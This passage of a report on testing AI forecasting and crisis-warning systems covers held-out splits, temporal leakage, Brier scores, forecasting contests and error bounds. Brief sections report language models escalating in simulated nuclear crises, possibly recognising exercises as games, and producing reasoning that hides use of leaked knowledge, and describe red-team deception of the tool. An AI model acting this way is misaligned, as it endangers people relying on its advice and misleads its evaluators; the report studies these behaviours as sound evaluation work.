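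Held-out regions should be large enough to keep neighbouring countries together, because violence and refugees cross borders. *CITYREP* (2026), a benchmark of city data, holds out blocks of territory for a similar reason. It found that random splits inflated scores most where the data points were close together.

Testing a model on several kinds of data split helps to locate its weaknesses. *Beyond Group Splits* (2026) predicted the remaining shelf life of fruit from photographs. The typical error was 2.42 days on random splits, 3.07 days when the test used fruits absent from the training data, and 4.68 days when it used a storage method absent from the training data. Most of the extra error therefore came from the new storage method.

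Gains in conflict forecasting can also shrink when a method is tested on new countries. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) asked language models whether deaths in a conflict would soon rise by more than 30%. Their method had a model diagnose why it was uncertain and then respond according to the diagnosis. In the five countries of the main experiment, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.278 to 0.379. In 12 other countries, the score was 0.280 with the method and 0.260 without it. That difference could be chance, and a simpler method did slightly better than both. The test on these 12 countries was also weak, because five of them had so few escalations that every method scored zero there.

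### WILDS and what came after it

*WILDS* (2020) brought together ten datasets for testing models on data that differ from their training data. A model that detected tumours in tissue images was 93.2% accurate at familiar hospitals and 70.3% accurate at a new one. Another model, which classified land use from satellite images, was tested on images from later years than those it was trained on. It was 32.3% accurate in its worst region, compared with 48.6% when its training data included some images from those later years.

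The second comparison is better because it tests both versions on the same images. New cases may simply be harder. Wheat, for instance, grows more densely in some regions, and a model will miss more ears there even if it was trained on local photographs. *WILDS* also found that shifts can compound. In the land-use data, the gap between regions appeared only when the test images also came from later years, so a tester should try later years in unseen regions as well as each change separately.

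The drops don't indicate how much damage a typical shift does, because the team chose datasets with large drops and left out some real shifts that had caused no drop.

No single benchmark has replaced *WILDS*. *Wild-Time* (2022) added seven datasets that change over time, and *ODP-Bench* draws on 29 datasets, some of them from *WILDS*. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) still uses two of the original *WILDS* datasets as hard tests. General-purpose models can do poorly on these tests without fine-tuning. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), one such model labelled 16% of the satellite images correctly before fine-tuning on the task and 73% afterward.

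Benchmarks used to blur or compress images to make them unfamiliar, but models trained on the web have already seen many such images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six new distortions, on which the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

Testers often can't check whether a case is unfamiliar to a model, because suppliers keep their training data secret. *OODBench* (2026) looks for overlap with the training data of open models, and for closed models it treats a drop in performance as evidence of unfamiliarity. This evidence is weak, since a drop may only mean that the cases are hard.

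### The crisis-warning tool in unfamiliar regions

The testers sort the 40 countries into ten regions of four, train the tool on nine regions and test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested it on all ten. The tool now catches 36 of the 120 violent months and raises 114 false alarms.

| | Random split | Whole regions held out | Always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 92% | 95% |
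| Recall | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Precision | 60% | 24% | Undefined |
| Quiet months with a false alarm | 2.1% | 5% | 0% |

Both tests cover the same 2,400 country-months and use the same amount of training data, so the difference is not due to harder cases or a smaller training set.

Accuracy falls only slightly, because most months are quiet, but it is now below the baseline's. The drop in recall shows that half of the tool's catches depended on having other months from the same region. Precision is low enough that anyone working with the alarms would find three in four wrong, and false alarms average 1.9 a month over the five years, up from 0.8.

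The tool has still learned something general, since its 150 alarms caught 36 violent months, compared with the seven or eight that random placement would catch. But the 36 months lost amount to only about seven crises of average length, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The drop also has several possible causes. The tool may have been matching months from the same crisis or relying on the names of leaders and newspapers, or violence may start differently in different regions. The testers can tell these causes apart by holding out whole crises while keeping other data from the same countries in the training set. If recall falls to about 30% in that test too, the unfamiliar region isn't the main problem. They can then replace names with neutral labels and see whether the score changes.

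### When the model has already read about the test

Holding out a region works only if it was absent from all of the system's training data. A language model's pretraining data probably covers most of the 24 crises, even if the testers leave them out of fine-tuning. A test on past events then partly measures memory, a problem known as temporal leakage.

The leak needn't be complete to spoil the test. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model it as a pull towards the truth. Let p be the forecast the model would have made honestly, y the outcome (1 or 0), and w the strength of the leak:

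leaked forecast = (1 − w)p + wy

The usual measure of error here is the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The leak multiplies it by (1 − w)². Suppose that without the leak, a model would have given a 30% chance to a crisis that did break out. Its Brier score would be 0.7² = 0.49. With w = 0.5, the forecast becomes 65% and the score falls by three quarters, to about 0.12. The leak lowers the score most for events that were hard to predict, which matter most to a tester in a poorly understood domain.

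Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy's documents included the outcomes of the test questions. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of the questions than on the easiest fifth.

Search tools can also leak later information into a test. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) used Google's date filter to look for pages published before each question's cut-off. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41% a page gave the answer, often because someone had updated an old page. Forecasts based on the leaking pages had an average Brier score of 0.10, compared with 0.24 for forecasts based on clean pages (lower is better).

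Even the choice of questions can give away answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" could not have been settled before then. A tester should use only questions for which every possible answer could have been settled by the test date.

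Telling a model to disregard part of its training data doesn't work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instructed nine models to use only what was known before 2023. This closed 48% of the gap between their scores on events they had probably read about and events they couldn't have, and only 33% for politics. The models' written reasoning seldom mentioned later events, so reading it wouldn't have revealed the problem.

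Some of the remaining gap, however, may not come from leaked answers. Models legitimately have more information about the period just before their training data end, so a simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable. Zhang and Stadie ran that comparison on five leading models, using only questions settled after their training had ended. Four of the five appeared to have leaks, although their training data could not have contained the answers.

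One recommended test is to look for a sudden jump in performance at the date the training data end, since genuine knowledge should fade gradually. Another option is to compare the model with a similar one that couldn't have seen the answers. Comparison with archived forecasts from related models showed a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cut-off. Comparison with other companies' models showed a smaller jump that could have been due to chance.

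The surest remedy is to test on events later than the training data, and preferably to record the forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues advise using events after the model's release date, or leaving a margin of some months after the stated cut-off, because the training data may extend past it. If the model uses search, testers can give it a frozen copy of the web from before the events. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) describes models trained only on text from before set dates, but a ministry would not buy these models.

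Waiting for new events is slow. At the past rate, the 40 countries would have about five new crises a year, and a new version of the model may arrive before the second or third crisis.

### Repeating and rewording the question

Testers can measure whether the system gives consistent answers even before they have ground truth. They run each case several times unchanged, then reword the question and run it again.

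*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores repeated runs of each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Ten successes in ten runs score 1, nine score 0.64 and five score 0. Ten failures also score 1, because the formula measures consistency rather than skill. To measure the effect of rewording, the paper divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals. This ratio misses changes when as many answers become wrong as become right, so testers should also count the changed answers. Across 15 models, large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability, though stronger models have come out since.

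This noise can hide small differences between systems. One version of Nemkova and Indukuri's method had F1 scores of 0.282, 0.291 and 0.305 in three identical runs. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is almost three times that version's apparent lead of 0.008 over a simpler one. The gene-ranking experiment showed that a system can give steady answers to one wording but different answers when the wording changes.

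### Choosing new cases from a model of the conditions

Past data may contain few examples of some permitted conditions, so testers also have to build cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes a way to choose them. Testers list the things that can occur and their attributes, divide each attribute into classes, and estimate how often each class occurs and how it depends on the others. An algorithm uses these estimates to calculate a probability for every combination, and testers draw cases according to those probabilities.

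The paper's example is a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the right figure there is 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated it by reweighting the old results.

An average can still hide a high failure rate in one group. In another of the paper's examples, a railway system misses light-skinned people on the track once in ten billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which meets the requirement even though the rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. Testers should therefore also sample the groups and conditions that matter separately.

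The method depends on a complete list of possible events. An unlisted event has a probability of zero in the model, so it won't appear even in a million sampled cases. The method also needs frequencies, which aren't always available. Official statistics can supply the ratio of cats to dogs, but not the probability that an army splits during an internet shutdown.

### Changing known cases and inserting new events

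Testers can make a familiar case strange by changing one fact or rule. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, developed a procedure for AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer:

1. Collect runs in which an agent succeeds, and list what they take for granted, such as permission to save files in a certain folder.
2. Make one of those assumptions false without changing the task.
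3. Check that the old solution now fails and that another one works.
4. Run the agents without telling them about the change, and compare the scores.

GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5% on the easiest of three sets of tasks and from 88.8% to 79.7% on the hardest. Across seven models, the average drops on those two sets were 31 and 17 percentage points. Agents often met evidence of the change but didn't work out what had caused the trouble, and telling them about the change recovered much of the loss. As with *WILDS*, the drops partly reflect selection, since the team kept only changes that defeated the old solution. The team also kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 could sometimes solve, which may have given that model an advantage.

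No program can check the answer in a political case. The crisis-warning tool's testers could take the reports from a real month before a coup and add an invented law that assigns the army to guard polling stations. Nobody knows what would have happened next, but analysts can agree beforehand that the soldiers' presence should now be weaker evidence of a coup. The testers can then check whether the tool rates a coup as less likely. As a control, they should also change something irrelevant, such as the name of the capital, and check that the answer stays the same.

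Testers can go further by inserting a new kind of event. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) does this in a simulated property game, for instance by adding a type of building besides houses and hotels, or by loading the dice. To test the tool, testers could write a month of reports about a bloodless blockade or a famine, neither of which occurs in its data. This exposes outcomes the tool is missing and false confidence in its answers. But convincing reports take analysts days to write, and unconvincing ones may confuse the tool for reasons unrelated to the event.

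### Deception, simulations and wargames

Data that is unfamiliar by chance doesn't test how the tool copes with an opponent, so the ministry also needs a team that tries to deceive it, preferably people who didn't build it. The team gets the knowledge, time and money that a hostile government might have, and may do only what such a government could do, such as planting reports or closing a newspaper. The useful result is how much effort a successful deception takes. If ten planted reports of calm among 200 are enough to cancel an alarm, a government could do it in an afternoon. The team's failure would be much weaker evidence than its success, because a real opponent may have more time or a better idea.

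Misleading signals can also occur when nobody is trying to deceive. Nemkova and Indukuri isolated 116 cases in which violence dipped shortly before the forecast period. Their best method had an F1 score of 0.255 on these cases, compared with 0.926 on 29 cases with a clear trend. The 116 cases are the closest their data come to a deception test, but nobody was adapting to the model.

A wargame tests the tool with people who adapt. They play the government, the army and the opposition, while umpires decide the results. After each turn, the testers write the news reports that the tool would have received, and it forecasts the next turn. They show its alarms to the players in only half of the games. Comparing the two halves shows how much people's reactions to the alarms change the tool's record, which no test on old data can measure. But each game occupies a room of experts for days, so testers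 can run only a few. A computer simulation can run thousands of times, but a high score there may only mean that the tool's forecasts match the programmers' theory of politics. Language models could replace the human players cheaply, if they behaved as people do in a crisis.

These invented surprises are limited to what the testing team can imagine. Inviting historians, or people from the countries concerned, will widen the range. Testers can also use real surprises from before the period the data covers, though a language model will have read about those. If the tool copes with nine of twelve invented events, the testers can report which three it failed on so that the developers can work on them. The 75% success rate doesn't predict how often the tool will cope with real surprises, because the twelve events are not a sample of those.

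## Scoring forecasts and judgments whose answers come late or never

Testers need correct answers to score an AI system's output against, but in a poorly understood domain those answers may take years to arrive or never exist. When a ministry asks an AI system about a country where tensions are high, the reply may contain three kinds of output, and a tester has to score each one differently.

| Output | Example | When the answer arrives | How to score it |
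|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "There is a 30% chance of serious violence next month" | Within weeks or months | Compare the probability with the outcome |
| Assessment | "The president will probably lose control of the north by the end of 2029" | After years | Score early signs and revisions |
| Judgment | "It is wiser to withdraw the embassy's staff now than to wait" | Never, because the ministry sees the result of only one choice | Check expert agreement, consistency and sources |

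### Scoring a probability

Forecasts of 55% and 95% both amount to "yes", but they express very different confidence, as Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, point out. The Brier score takes the difference into account:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.25 by saying 10%.

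Low Brier scores, like high accuracy, are easy to get when events are rare. A baseline that always forecasts the crisis-warning tool's 5% base rate scores 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475. Suppose the developers release a version of the tool that gives a probability of 95% in the 120 country-months where the original raised an alarm and 1% in the other 2,280. If its Brier score is 0.038, its error is a fifth lower than the baseline's (1 − 0.038 ÷ 0.0475 = 0.2).

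A Brier score combines two abilities. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases where the event happens. The baseline is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination at all. The tool discriminates well but is badly calibrated, because only 60% of the months it rated at 95% turned violent. Li and colleagues separate the two with a standard formula, the Murphy decomposition:

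Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the penalty for poor calibration, resolution is the credit for discrimination, and uncertainty is the score for always stating the base rate. The tool's score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.0062 − 0.0159 + 0.0475 = 0.0378.

Developers can repair calibration without retraining the tool. If they replace its probabilities of 95% and 1% with 60% and 2%, the score improves to 0.032, a third lower than the baseline's. But the repair works only where events occur at the same frequencies as in the data used to choose the new probabilities. When the testers held out whole regions, only 24% of the alarms were correct. The repaired probabilities would score 0.053 there, worse than always forecasting 5%.

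### How a few events decide the ranking

The 48 missed months and 48 false alarms, out of 2,400 country-months, account for more than 99% of the tool's total squared error. Rankings can therefore depend on very few events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of next year's 480 country-months a 1% chance of a new crisis, and another does the same for 470 of them but gives the other ten a 50% chance. The second forecaster gets the better score if crises begin in three of those ten country-months, but the first does if they begin in only two.

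The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) compared three models that forecast conflict deaths with a baseline that always predicts zero. On 2018 data, the baseline had the smallest average error when the comparison used only each model's most likely number of deaths (0.144, against 0.149 to 0.154 for the models). All three models beat the baseline on a score that uses the whole range of predicted probabilities (0.130 to 0.138, against 0.144). The most likely number of deaths is nearly always zero, so the first measure gives a model no credit for identifying places where a massacre is possible.

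### How well AI systems forecast

The forecasting website Metaculus runs regular contests between AI bots and professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, and combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the teams finished close together.

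Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap narrowed further in the summer. The professionals led the bot team by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 1.25 in the spring and 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Chance could easily produce a lead as small as the summer's (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, compared with nine in the spring. A larger team of all 274 bots did worse, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

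The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and AI systems. In the spring, people came first and second and an AI came third. An AI then won the summer Cup, the first such win, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026), so it has no winner yet. A Cup has only about fifty questions, and the blogger Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, warns that luck plays a large part. A rank also depends on the comparison group. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup. It was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group.

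ForecastBench, an ongoing test from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Its index gives 100 for perfect foresight and 50 for always saying 50%. In October 2026, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8, according to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026). The best forecasters, human or AI, therefore score closer to 50 than to 100. A forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't.

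Some ForecastBench questions come from databases of conflict, economics and share prices, and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events. AI systems matched superforecasters on the database questions in May 2026. By July, a system from Cassi AI was slightly ahead of superforecasters on the market questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute considers the market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often concern novel, one-off events.

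The human forecasts in this comparison are out of date. Superforecasters made them in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty with a statistical extrapolation that it says becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions concern weather, sports and finance, where access to data matters more than judgment, and that with enough entries, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but both points are sound.

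Another objection is that entrants are given the current market price for the market questions and could do well just by copying it. A ministry facing an obscure crisis may have no such price. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 entrants, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten the market price after a correction for the number of tests.

Despite these reservations, the progress is large, and the Metaculus contests don't share the problem of the old baseline. The best AI systems now do about as well as very good human forecasters on clearly defined, short-term questions.

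### Markets against conflict and politics

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that every model it tested scored better on politics than on economics and finance, even though finance has more data and faster feedback, which we might expect to make it easier to forecast. Li and colleagues found no consistent pattern when they gave six older models questions from the prediction market Polymarket without letting them search for news. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.101 on finance, while the later Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 and 0.218 (lower is better). These figures rest on only 34 questions about geopolitics and 14 about finance, so a few unexpected outcomes could have produced them.

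Raw Brier scores are also a poor way to compare a model's skill across subjects. If only 10% of the political questions end in "yes", because governments usually survive and treaties usually hold, always forecasting 10% scores 0.09. If half of the financial questions end in "yes", always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. A model that scored 0.10 on politics and 0.20 on finance would look better at politics, although it had beaten the baseline only in finance. A tester should therefore calculate, for each subject, the share of the baseline's error that the model removes.

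Models' reliability also depends on the kind of political question. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked models about a war while it was going on and concluded that they were more reliable at tracing its economic effects than at interpreting what the two sides intended, though a ministry usually needs to know about both.

### What contest questions leave out

Before a question enters a forecasting contest, someone has noticed that the issue matters, defined the possible outcomes and set a deadline. In a new kind of crisis, these tasks are much of an analyst's work. A system could correctly forecast whether a president will resign by June but fail to mention that the army has taken over the polling stations, because no question covered it. A tester can check whether the system notices such developments by giving it the month's reports without a forecasting question, asking what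 deserves attention, and comparing its list with one that analysts drew up independently.

Ministers also ask what will happen if they act. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional forecasts about a year ago and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought current systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts.

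Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer the minister's question. Violence is more likely in months when embassies evacuate, because embassies evacuate when they expect violence, but this doesn't mean evacuations cause the violence. The institute is studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes. A tester can score a causal forecast directly only in a simulation like this.

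Forecasting skill can also fail to carry over to a fast-changing subject. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. One miss proves little, because one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. But Alexander says these forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and chance is a less plausible explanation for repeated errors in the same direction.

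### Assessments that take years to settle

A long-term assessment should state at the start what would count as right, who will decide and when. The deadline can change the result. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* gave each question at least a week to settle, and acknowledges that a longer or shorter period could have changed some of the answers.

In the meantime, a tester can score forecasts of intermediate signs. Suppose a language model gives a 40% chance that the president will lose control of the north by the end of 2029. Analysts choose in advance a sign that should appear sooner, such as the government ceasing to pay northern teachers within six months. The model puts the chance of this at 80% if the president is going to lose the north and 20% if not. Its answers together imply a 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% chance that the pay will stop within six months, and the tester can score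 that forecast when the six months are over.

If the pay stops, the model's own figures imply that its estimate for the north should rise to 0.32 ÷ 0.44, or about 73%. If its estimate stays at 40% and it has no new evidence pointing the other way, its answers contradict each other. A tester needs many such signs, since one proves little. Good scores on them would show that the model follows events in the north closely, but not that unpaid teachers really predict the loss of a province. The tester has to rely on history or the analysts' judgment for that link.

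Testers can also learn from how a model revises its estimates, years before any of its assessments is settled. A forecaster that expects to say 60% next month should say 60% now, so nobody should be able to predict which way its estimates will move. If increases in a model's estimates are usually followed by further increases across a large set of assessments, the model is reacting too slowly to news.

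### Judgments that nobody can settle

When no outcome will ever show which course was wiser, testers often ask experts. They should ask each one separately, without revealing which recommendations came from the AI, and first measure how far the experts agree with one another. Suppose two experts each call 80 of 100 recommendations sound, and give the same verdict on 74 of them. That sounds like strong agreement, but two people who handed out the same numbers of verdicts at random would agree on 68. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

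κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The experts' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.74 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Because the experts agree so little with each other, the AI's agreement with one of them is weak evidence that it is right. It would be better evidence if the experts largely agreed, but they may share a mistaken theory, and the AI may have learned it from their books.

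Consistency checks don't need experts. A model shouldn't rate a coup followed by a civil war as more likely than a coup. If it recommends evacuation when the risk of violence is 30%, it should also recommend it at 60%, all else equal. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Consistency is weak evidence of skill, since a baseline that always outputs 5% would pass the first check.

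Testers can also check the facts behind a recommendation by counting how many of its factual claims the cited reports support. Several newspapers repeating one agency's story should count as one source. Testers should be more cautious about the reasoning the model gives. Harford observes that experts and language models share "a talent for plausible self-justification". It is better to remove the report that the model cites as decisive and ask again. If the recommendation and the model's confidence stay the same, the report probably wasn't decisive.

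These checks can expose a bad adviser, but they can't measure how often a good one is right. If a supplier says its model gives the right strategic advice 90% of the time, it has probably measured how often the model agrees with somebody's judgment.

### Language models in simulated crises

Several studies have put language models in charge of imaginary states. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five models reacted to one another over a simulated 14-day crisis. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating to starting a war. All were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, and none reduced tensions over the course of a simulation. In another test, which asked models for foreign-policy recommendations, the small model Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when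 they played the United States.

More recent models behave in more sophisticated ways but still escalate. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) summarises a simulation by Payne in which leading models ran opposing states in a nuclear crisis. Their behaviour fitted several classic theories of strategy, but the norm against using nuclear weapons didn't restrain them. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side yield. Under pressure, the models scaled back their violence but never made concessions or withdrew.

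The benchmark also cites research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English. In other work, rewording the prompt or running it again changed the models' decisions. The benchmark therefore repeats each scenario and varies its framing.

Such studies can show that one model is more aggressive than another in the same scenario, or that a model's advice depends on something irrelevant. If a recommendation to launch a strike changes with the language of the prompt, it can't be based only on the facts of the case, which is a good reason not to act on a single answer.

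The studies can't show that a decision to escalate was wrong, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. A model that always recommended talks would score as the safest on an escalation scale, even if its advice allowed an invasion to succeed. The simulations are also weak evidence of how often a model would recommend force in a real crisis, because the researchers decide which actions are available and a model may recognise the exercise as a game and play to win.

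### Comparing AI with the analysts it would help

A ministry that rejects an AI system for its errors will rely on analysts, who also make errors. Tetlock's study found experts poor at long-term political forecasting, but working intelligence analysts have done better. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found both calibration and discrimination very good. When the analysts were miscalibrated, they were mainly too cautious. The questions may explain part of the difference, because Tetlock set the questions for his experts, while the analysts' forecasts came from their own reports.

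Good Judgment claims, in a statement reproduced by Longterm Wiki, that its superforecasters were over 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. That is a company's claim about its own product, but if it is right and AI now equals superforecasters, AI may already forecast better than many analysts. The comparisons of superforecasters with analysts and with AI used different questions in different years, so a ministry would learn more by giving its analysts and the AI the same questions on the same day.

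The argument for accepting an imperfect system is that it only has to do better than the analysts it helps. If analysts miss 40% of new crises and an AI misses 30%, a ministry that refuses to use the AI will be surprised more often. This argument is hard to fault for a single ministry judging its own average results.

The main reply is that users of the same system share its errors. Suppose ten allied ministries each rely on their own analysts, who miss 40% of crises independently of one another. The chance that all ten miss the same crisis is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. If they all rely on one AI that misses 30%, an average of seven ministries are warned of each crisis instead of six, but in 30% of crises none is warned. An opponent who learns to deceive that AI can deceive all ten ministries. Real analysts read many of the same reports and talk to each other, so their errors aren't independent,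 and the difference is smaller than in this calculation.

Buying models from different suppliers would help only somewhat. On events after 2024, Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.62 between different models' squared errors, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together exactly. Some of this correlation reflects questions that would have been hard for anyone, including the analysts.

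## Putting a bound on the error rate

An error bound is a figure that a system's error rate will not exceed, at a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. A ministry needs one because the crisis-warning tool's 4% error rate is only an estimate from one test. Testers can calculate a bound for cases like those in the test by counting errors, but for any other cases they also have to assume something about how those cases relate to the tested ones.

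### Counting errors under tested conditions

Suppose a system has a true error rate p, and testers draw n independent cases from the population on which people will use it. The binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k errors, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k cases go wrong:

P(k errors) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The testers know k and want to estimate p. For a 95% interval, they discard every value of p for which the probability of k or more errors, or of k or fewer, is less than 2.5%. The remaining values form the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval. Over many tests, such intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. For the tool's 96 errors in 2,400 country-months, the interval runs from about 3% to 5%, if the country-months are independent.

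Many evaluations of language models instead use the normal approximation, which extends about two standard errors either side of the observed rate. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tried it on simulated tests with known true answers. With 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right, the approximation gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one, because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. A ministry that prefers to err on the side of caution can reasonably keep the exact interval.

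If there are no errors at all, the calculation is short. A system with error rate p gets n independent cases right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers can rule out any p that makes this less than 5%, which leaves:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

To claim an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence, testers need 299 successes in a row, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, they need 2,995. Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same bound, a shortcut known as the rule of three. A single error raises the first requirement from 299 cases to 473, and the testers have to fix the number of cases in advance. If the developers repair the system after a failure, the count starts again, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

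Short tests without failures are therefore weak evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight sets of prompts that try to make a model produce harmful answers. A model that did so once in 1,000 attempts would have a 73% chance of passing one set of 313 prompts without a failure. The largest set had 2,100 prompts, still too few to show a rate below 0.1%.

### Why linked cases count for less

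The tool flagged 72 of 120 violent country-months. If these were 120 independent cases, the exact interval for its recall would be 51% to 69%. But suppose the 120 months came from 24 crises, and the tool flagged every month of 14 crises and missed the other ten completely. The test then has only 24 independent cases, and the interval for 14 of 24 is 37% to 78%, more than twice as wide.

Real cases usually fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians use this approximation:

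effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of months in a typical crisis and ρ is the correlation between results in the same crisis. With n = 120 and m = 5, the effective sample size is 120 if ρ is 0, 40 if ρ is 0.5 and 24 if ρ is 1. Testers who can't estimate ρ should use the number of crises, 24, as the sample size. Even that may be too high if a coup in one country set off a coup next door. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for linked questions is unreliable in small tests, and recommend a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

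The ministry claimed in writing that the tool would catch at least 50% of new crises, with 95% confidence. The tool caught 14 of 24 in the test, so the lower limit at that confidence is only 40%, and the test doesn't support the claim. A tool that catches half of all crises would catch 14 or more out of 24 about 27% of the time. To support the claim, the tool would have needed to catch at least 17. Even a perfect record on 24 crises would be compatible with a miss rate of nearly 12%. Showing a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence would require 299 crises without a miss, which would take 60 years at five crises a year.

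The claim also included a limit on false alarms of 3% of quiet months. The tool raised false alarms in 48 of 2,280 quiet months, or 2.1%. If the false alarms were independent, the upper limit on the rate is 2.7% and the tool passes. But if they came in runs of three months, the test effectively contains 16 false alarms in 760 three-month blocks, which raises the upper limit to about 3.2%, and the tool fails.

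If the testers check two thresholds and each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes the standard remedy, the Bonferroni method, which divides the allowed 5% chance of error between the checks. The ministry would then use 97.5% confidence for each threshold to have 95% confidence in both together.

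### The worst-performing group

A bound on the average error rate doesn't necessarily hold for each group. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested image classifiers that return a short list of possible labels, which should include the right one 90% of the time. When the images changed from clip art to photographs, the lists included the right label 98% of the time on average, but only 19% of the time for the worst of the 65 kinds of object.

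There are too few crises to give the ministry a useful bound for each of its ten regions, though it would naturally want one. If six regions had two crises each and four had three, and the tool's true recall was 60% everywhere, there would be a 73% chance that it missed every crisis in at least one region by luck alone. If the tool missed all three crises in one region, its recall there could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. A Bonferroni correction for looking at ten regions raises that limit to 83%.

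The testers should therefore choose a few groups before they see the results, starting with those where a mistake would do the most harm, and collect more cases for them. If they can't collect more cases for a group, they should report its wide interval beside the average. If the group is a region, for example, a minister with an embassy there can then see how little the test established about it.

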